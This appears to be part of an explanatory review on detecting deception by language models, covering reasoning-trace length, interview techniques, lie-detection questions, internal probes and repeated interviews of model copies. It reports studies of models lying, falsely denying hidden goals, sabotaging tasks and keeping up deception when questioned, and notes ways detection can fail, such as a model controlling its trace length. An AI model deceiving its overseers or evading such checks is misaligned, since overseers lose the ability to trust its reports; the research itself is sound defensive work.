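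The length of a trace also depends on things unrelated to lying. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when the system discarded its earlier reasoning, and about 3,600 when the system kept it. This 57% drop is slightly larger than the difference between GPT-OSS's traces when it lied and when it told the truth. An interviewer comparing two conversations could therefore take a shorter trace as a sign of honesty when it was shorter only because the system had kept the earlier reasoning.

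### More thinking, more honesty

The models in these experiments lied because researchers told them to. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) looked for models that deceive without being told to. In a 2026 revision, they report that four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, wrote longer traces when they misreported their own actions. These models had not been given a liar's role, so confusion about the role can't explain the extra length. But Taylor and Bergen made this comparison after the fact, and some situations may produce both long traces and misreporting without either causing the other.

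In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) had models either answer immediately or reason first, for up to 64 sentences, and recorded whether they chose to be honest. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

When the models answered immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. They were more honest when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased their honesty further. Deceptive choices were also less stable. When Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemma, generated a new answer or added random noise to the model's internal activity, deceptive choices were much more likely to become honest than honest choices were to become deceptive.

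The content of the traces explained only part of this. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash read another model's traces, cut off before they revealed the decision, and predict what the model would choose. It correctly predicted 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones, no better than guessing. Many of the traces read like balanced summaries of the arguments for each option, so a deceptive choice at the end could come as a surprise.

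These results count against the simple theory that lying takes more thought than telling the truth. If it did, a model with no time to think should fall back on honesty, and more time should make deception easier. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, but the models became more honest. An interviewer who hurried a model in the hope of getting the truth might therefore get more deception.

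However, the experiment does not show that lying takes a model no extra reasoning. The models only had to recommend a course of action, not invent a false story or defend it. A model could recommend lying immediately but still need a long reasoning trace to tell the lie.

The longer traces and the shift towards honesty could both come from a tendency towards honesty, perhaps a product of training. If models drift towards honesty as they reason, a model that is free to choose will tend to end up honest, while a model instructed to lie will have to keep returning to its instructions, which makes its trace longer. Morales and colleagues suggest something similar.

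Taylor and Bergen found that models trained to reason misreported more often than versions without that training, which complicates this account. Perhaps reasoning makes a model more honest when it is weighing an ethical dilemma and more deceptive when it is pursuing its own advantage. No experiment has compared the two situations using the same models and the same measure of deception.

### Limits that may not last

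One objection is that training could remove most of these limits. Gong trained very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the N-back task alone. The two-layer versions had a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N up to 6, so this type of network does not have to get worse as N grows. The pretrained models may decline only because their training did not require this skill.

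Increasing a model's size is less certain to remove these limits. In Gong's experiment, larger models did much better than smaller ones when N was small but only a little better when it was large. They also improved more than smaller models when Gong suppressed the competing letters, which suggests that interference was still limiting them. Chattaraj and Raj found no reliable advantage for larger models in recalling the latest value. Still, Claude 4.5 Opus came close to full marks by some method, and a model can preserve a hidden choice in a few lines of private notes.

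The extra reasoning tokens may be easier still to eliminate. If they come from a conflict with honesty training, a model trained to deceive might write no more reasoning for a lie than for a truth. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated model could also learn to control the length of its reasoning trace, or to leave it out.

Even if the difference lasts, nobody has shown that it can be used to identify individual lies. Morales and colleagues compared averages over thousands of answers and say that this remains untested. Individual lies might be hard to detect. If the logarithms of trace lengths follow a bell curve, and about two-thirds of traces fall between half and twice the typical length for their role, the best length cut-off would classify 53% of Gemma's answers correctly, 70% of GPT-OSS's and 79% of Qwen's. The real spread could be wider or narrower.

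To choose that cut-off, the interviewer would also need to know how long the model's honest and dishonest traces usually are for similar questions. OpenAI shows developers the number of reasoning tokens but not the raw text, which makes counting tokens attractive. But a count of 800 could mean that the model was lying or that the question was hard, and the interviewer can't tell which without an honest answer to the same question for comparison.

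## Interviewing methods tried on language models

Researchers can often compare a lying model's answers with those of a model that has nothing to hide by asking both the same question. They have seldom done this with the methods that psychologists developed for people. There seem to be no published experiments that ask a lying model to tell its story backwards or that compare early and late disclosure of evidence. One study comes close to testing unexpected questions. Most of the other work relies on questions that a detective would not ask.

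### Telling the story backwards

Reverse-order recall is meant to overload liars or help truth tellers remember more. Neither effect is likely in a model that can reread its own story. Models do confuse similar items, but nobody has shown that lying makes them do so more often.

In the nearest experiment, *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) shuffled clues rather than events to test whether a particular person appeared in a model's training data. They gave OpenLLaMA-7B, a small open model, a name followed by 20 related names and asked who the person was. Then they repeated the question with the related names in other orders, an idea they took partly from the reverse-order instruction in the cognitive interview. If the person was in the training data, the answers should stay much the same. Zhu and Yang tested 1,000 people from Wikipedia and 1,000 invented ones, and their best classifier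 was right about 93% of the time on names it had not seen before.

This tested the model's knowledge, not lying, because the model was not hiding anything. The invented people may also have been easy to spot. The clues for a real person all came from one article, while those for an invented person came from 20 unrelated articles, and that mix alone could make a model's answers vary.

A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could give a model the used car's service history and have it describe the history to a buyer, honestly in some conversations and hiding the collision in others. Half of each group would go forwards and half backwards. If *E* is the average number of errors, leaving aside the hidden collision, the overload theory predicts that

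E(lying, backwards) − E(lying, forwards) > E(honest, backwards) − E(honest, forwards)

The researchers would need to run this with and without a reasoning trace, because a model with a trace can privately put the entries in order before it answers.

### Questions the instructions do not cover

Unexpected questions work only when the liar has no true answer to draw on, as when a model claims to have done work it never did. The model will not hesitate as a person might, so the interviewer has to check whether its answer is wrong or differs from the answer another copy of the model gives.

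In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) put questions of this kind to AI agents, models that act on their own under someone's instructions. The agents wrote posts and comments modelled on those on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Some had instructions to take part honestly. Others had instructions to pursue and conceal an aim, such as promoting a product or getting other agents to reveal their passwords.

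A moderating model read what each agent had written and then asked up to three questions. One was about the agent's process and was meant to be unexpected, and another asked for checkable details. For the third, the moderator made a confident claim about the agent's aim and let the agent correct it. The third comes from the Scharff technique, in which an interviewer gets people to talk by seeming to know a great deal already.

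The moderator did not ask itself whether an answer sounded honest. It calculated how likely a model with each possible aim would be to write those words, and updated its estimate accordingly:

new P(aim) ∝ old P(aim) × e^(15.4 × s)

Here *s* is how much better than usual the aim explains the answer, in average log-probability per token. If *s* is 0.1 higher for covert promotion than for honest participation, the odds of promotion rise by a factor of e^1.54, or about 4.7.

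The scores below combine how well the moderator distinguished harmful agents from harmless ones and how well it identified the aim. A perfect score is 1.

| Questions asked | Familiar communities | New communities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 0.604 |
| Random questions | 0.637 | 0.601 |
| Process question only | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Checkable details only | 0.626 | 0.614 |
| Scharff claim only | 0.668 | 0.646 |
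| All three | 0.736 | 0.684 |

Random questions barely helped, so having more text to analyse does not by itself explain the improvement. The process question did help, unlike the planning questions that Bogaard and colleagues asked students. Asking for checkable details added almost nothing to the other two, perhaps because the moderator never checked the details.

This does not prove that surprise works on models, because Al-Lawati and colleagues did not compare questions that an agent's instructions had prepared it for with other questions. The agents also ran on small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and were concealing a purpose rather than defending a false account of events.

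Encouragingly, when the researchers told the harmful agents to behave harmlessly if a moderator questioned them, the moderator caught slightly more of them in familiar communities (71%, up from 67%). A second model, which read the answers and judged them in the ordinary way, caught fewer (53%, down from 64%), apparently because it took the agents' claims of innocence at face value.

In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) interviewed 63 people and 80 "persona agents", which are models playing an invented person or a public figure. Each interview had 50 questions, most of which built on previous answers. Five of the eight groups of agents contradicted themselves less often than the people did, but all eight gave fewer substantive answers. People answered substantively 86% of the time, compared with 81% for the most cooperative group of agents and 11% for the least cooperative.

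These agents were playing a role and had nothing to conceal, but an interviewer who counted evasive answers, the best cue in Masip's experiment, would still have suspected them.

### Evidence and bluff

Strategic use of evidence requires only that the suspect not know what evidence the interviewer has. It should therefore transfer to language models better than the other methods, as long as the evidence, such as a log of the model's actions, is outside the model's context window.

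Nobody seems to have tested it. Zhu and Yang borrowed the idea by revealing their clues one at a time, but again only to learn whether the model knew the person. The closest thing to an interrogation is the detective game in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026), where 33 people questioned a kidnapping suspect played by Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. Ten of them got a full confession, after an average of about 34 turns.

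Some of these players invented evidence. One told the suspect that the police could track a GPS device, although the story contained no such device, and the suspect confessed. Another pretended to be the suspect's lawyer and advised a confession. Interviewers trained in the strategic use of evidence would do neither, because both tactics can produce false confessions. A model that accepts any evidence put to it might also confess to something it had not done, but the game had no innocent suspect for comparison.

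The game offers some support for withholding real evidence. In this version, the suspect often made up alibis that were not in the game's script, such as a late trip to a depot for supplies. If a detective had held a record of the suspect's movements, each invented trip would have been a chance to catch a contradiction. Rahmati and Zhao counted these inventions as errors because players went looking for clues that did not exist.

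In a second version, a separate program chose which fact the suspect could reveal at each point, and none of the 33 players got a confession within the 20-minute limit. A deceiver built like this would be hard to persuade, because the part that produces its replies does not control which facts it can reveal.

A proper experiment could give models a software task and forbid them to open a certain file. The interviewer would have a log of each model's actions and reveal it either before or after asking what the model had done. The models interviewed would need to include honest ones, and the log should include some false entries. If a model admits to the false entries as readily as to the true ones, its admissions are worthless as evidence, and only the statements it made before seeing the log count.

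### Forty-eight unrelated questions

*How to Catch an AI Liar* was the first well-known attempt to catch a lying model by questioning it, and it used none of these methods. Pacchiardi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to lie about facts it could demonstrably state correctly, then asked it 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie. Some were about lying in general, such as whether lying is ever wrong, some were simple factual questions, and others had no right answer, including one in a made-up language.

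They turned the answers into a probability with logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

P(lie) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

Each *x* records one answer, and the weights *w* are those that best separate known lies from known truths. Pacchiardi and colleagues used 2,560 statements, half of them lies, and set aside 30% for testing. They then applied the same weights to other models and other kinds of lie.

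They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Source of the lies | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, on new topics | above 0.99 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
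| GPT-3.5 in roles with a reason to lie, such as sales | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they did not fully understand this result. The design makes it very unlikely that the lie left the model with less capacity for the questions that followed. The researchers reset the conversation to the point just after the lie each time they asked a question, so the model only ever had to deal with one. Each answer was a single word, and the model had no story to keep consistent with it.

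The questions seem to detect a readiness to go on lying. Across a range of prompts, the score had correlations between 0.84 and 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers. The score could be high when the model had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and it stayed low when the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a false one. If the burden of a past lie caused high scores, these results should have been reversed.

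The method has done less well in later tests. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute retested it with 50 unrelated questions, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves. They also trained 13 versions of two recent models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. One kind treated every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked, it said it did not know the user's gender.

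Cooney and colleagues checked that these models held the belief they denied by reading their reasoning traces and giving them new tasks where the belief mattered. The researchers compared the unrelated questions with two probes of the models' internal activity. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of truths that a detector classifies correctly.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
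|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |
| Probe on the statement itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |

The researchers set a strict cut-off so that the detectors would rarely flag ordinary conversations, which explains part of the fall. But the AUC for the unrelated questions, which does not depend on a cut-off, also fell, from 0.93 to 0.62. The method did badly even when the researchers put the gender secret in the model's instructions instead of training it in, so it may work mainly on simple lies like those in the original experiment.

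Another model that read the reasoning traces did much better, at 82%. It had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had chosen examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the trace.

### Keeping up the lie

One simple method is to ask the model whether it lied. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, it never admitted lying. It reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time under various follow-up questions, although nobody had told it to. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o1 usually kept up its deception when questioned afterwards. Apollo's researchers could tell false denials from true ones because they had a record of what the model had done.

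The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Llama suspect gave in to ten of 33 players, while Cooney's models learned to deny their secrets from example denials. Neither result is strong evidence of how long a current leading model would hold out if it lied for reasons of its own. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a more general pattern in three models told to state falsehoods. The models still rated the falsehoods as unlikely to be true, with average scores between 0.05 and 0.12, but their confidence in defending the same answers was higher, between 0.21 and 0.52.

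An interviewer should therefore word questions carefully. A lying model may answer "Would you stand by that?" and "Is that true?" differently, even though they sound like the same question to most people.

### Reading the model as it answers

A model that denies lying may still show signs of the lie internally. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. Most of the conversations ended with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The text showed which statements were false, so the researchers did not have to guess what a model believed.

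To use a probe, researchers add a follow-up question to a conversation and often write in the answer themselves, once as "yes" and once as "no". The probe scores each version from the model's internal activity, and they subtract one score from the other. Because the model does not choose the answer, this method is quite unlike an interview, where a detective learns mainly from how the suspect chooses to answer.

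The probes detected sabotage very well. In one set of tests, an agent worked on an ordinary task and, in some runs, also followed secret instructions to do something harmful. After each step, the agent was asked, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best model that monitored the agent by reading its actions. The difference is small, but a probe takes far less compute to run.

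Hidden goals are a fairer test of lie detection because nothing in the conversation gives the goal away. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, about goals they had and goals they did not, to compare false denials with honest ones. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one trained to do badly at mathematics.

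These figures look much better than the earlier ones for almost the same models, but Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the clearest examples. They dropped false denials that a monitor reading the reasoning trace had not flagged, and honest denials that it had flagged.

They also found that a simpler method worked as well. It compares the probability the model gives to an answer admitting the falsehood with the probability it gives to one denying it. Its median AUC on the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. A model can deny a goal every time and still assign a slightly higher probability to admitting it when the denial is false. Reading the model's internal activity therefore gave no advantage in detecting hidden goals, though the probes did beat this method at catching sabotage.

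For one of the eight models, the probe's accuracy depended on which users the model was talking to. Its makers had trained it to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With those customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. With users of the free service, towards whom the model behaved normally, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials, so an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would miss nearly all of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role with free users, may not "believe" it has the goal.

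Even with a 94% detection rate, the probe will flag mostly honest denials when lies are rare. If one denial in a hundred is false, it will flag about 94 false denials and 198 honest ones in every 10,000, so only about a third of the flagged denials will be lies.

Other probes have failed for reasons unrelated to lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, not including those trained on FIBS. In one test, a model was told to answer in square brackets, and the researchers put the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that had learned to detect instruction-following instead of lying would label the right answer a lie and the wrong one truthful. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. Many also made errors when a model played someone with false beliefs, such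 as a flat-earther. The FIBS probes were trained on much more varied examples and may do better, but they ought to face the same tests.

The probes depend on the model keeping some internal trace of what is true while it says something else, not on overloading it. That weakness is not one of the three that interviewers exploit in people, and finding it requires access to the model's internals, which the developer of a closed model may not give.

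### Many copies of one suspect

Even without special access to the model, an interviewer can save the conversation at the moment the story begins, ask a question, then go back to the saved point and ask again, which is impossible with a person. Each copy of the model answers without knowing what the others said.

Suppose that a lying model contradicts itself in 10% of fresh interviews. The chance of at least one contradiction in *n* interviews is

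1 − (1 − 0.10)ⁿ

which comes to 88% for 20 interviews. This looks like a powerful method until one tries it on an honest model. If honest mistakes produce a contradiction in 5% of interviews, 20 interviews will turn up at least one 64% of the time. If half of the models under suspicion are lying, a contradiction somewhere in the 20 raises the chance that this one is lying only from 50% to 58%.

Counting contradictions works better than waiting for one. In 200 interviews, the liar would produce about 20 and the honest model about 10. An interviewer who suspected any model with 15 or more would catch about 91% of such liars and wrongly suspect about 8% of honest models. Nobody could interview a person 200 times, but with a model the main obstacle is cost. The interviewer also has to measure how often models contradict themselves on the same kind of question when they are telling the truth.

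That rate may be well above 5%. When Kim and colleagues asked their persona agents basic questions about themselves again in a new session, the most consistent group gave matching answers 92% of the time and the least consistent 31%. Some of the variation may come from profiles that left out the answer, so each copy had to make one up even though it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test much like Huang's number-guessing game. Models were told to choose secretly from ten options, and copies of the same conversation later named different ones. An interviewer could easily mistake this inconsistency for deceit. When the conversation stated the choice, the two models recovered it in all 160 cases. Interviewers should therefore ask about things an honest model could look up in the text it has, such as the order of entries in a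 log.

Copies also share their training, so they may invent the same answer. If a model makes up a friend's name and picks each possible name with probability *pᵢ*, two copies will agree with probability *p₁*² + *p₂*² + … With four equally likely names, that is 25%. If one name has a 70% chance and the other three have 10% each, it is 52%. Agreement between two copies supports a story much less than agreement between two people does. An interviewer should choose questions that have many possible invented answers.

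Some evidence suggests that lying models sometimes vary their answers more than honest ones do. Yuan and colleagues found that small changes were more likely to turn a deceptive choice honest than to turn an honest choice deceptive. Models from China sometimes repeat official falsehoods about politically sensitive events and sometimes tell the truth. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 38% of a DeepSeek model's answers to questions about such events contained lies. Putting a few worked examples before the question cut this to 13%. Someone who asked the question once, in one way, could easily have got only the official version.

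Copies could also make the strategic use of evidence more effective. A detective can reveal a fingerprint only once, because the suspect then knows about it. An interviewer can show the log to one copy of a model before asking any questions and withhold it from another. An honest model that remembers what it did should give the same account in both interviews. If the first copy admits opening the forbidden file and the second denies it, seeing the log has changed the model's account, and the interviewer can go back to the saved point and try the next piece of evidence. An honest model that had lost its records would also change its account, so the interviewer has to check first what the model could still read.

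These methods assume that the interviewer controls the conversation. Someone who suspects a stranger's chatbot of running a scam may be unable to reset it, and if it keeps notes from earlier conversations, a second interview will not be independent of the first.
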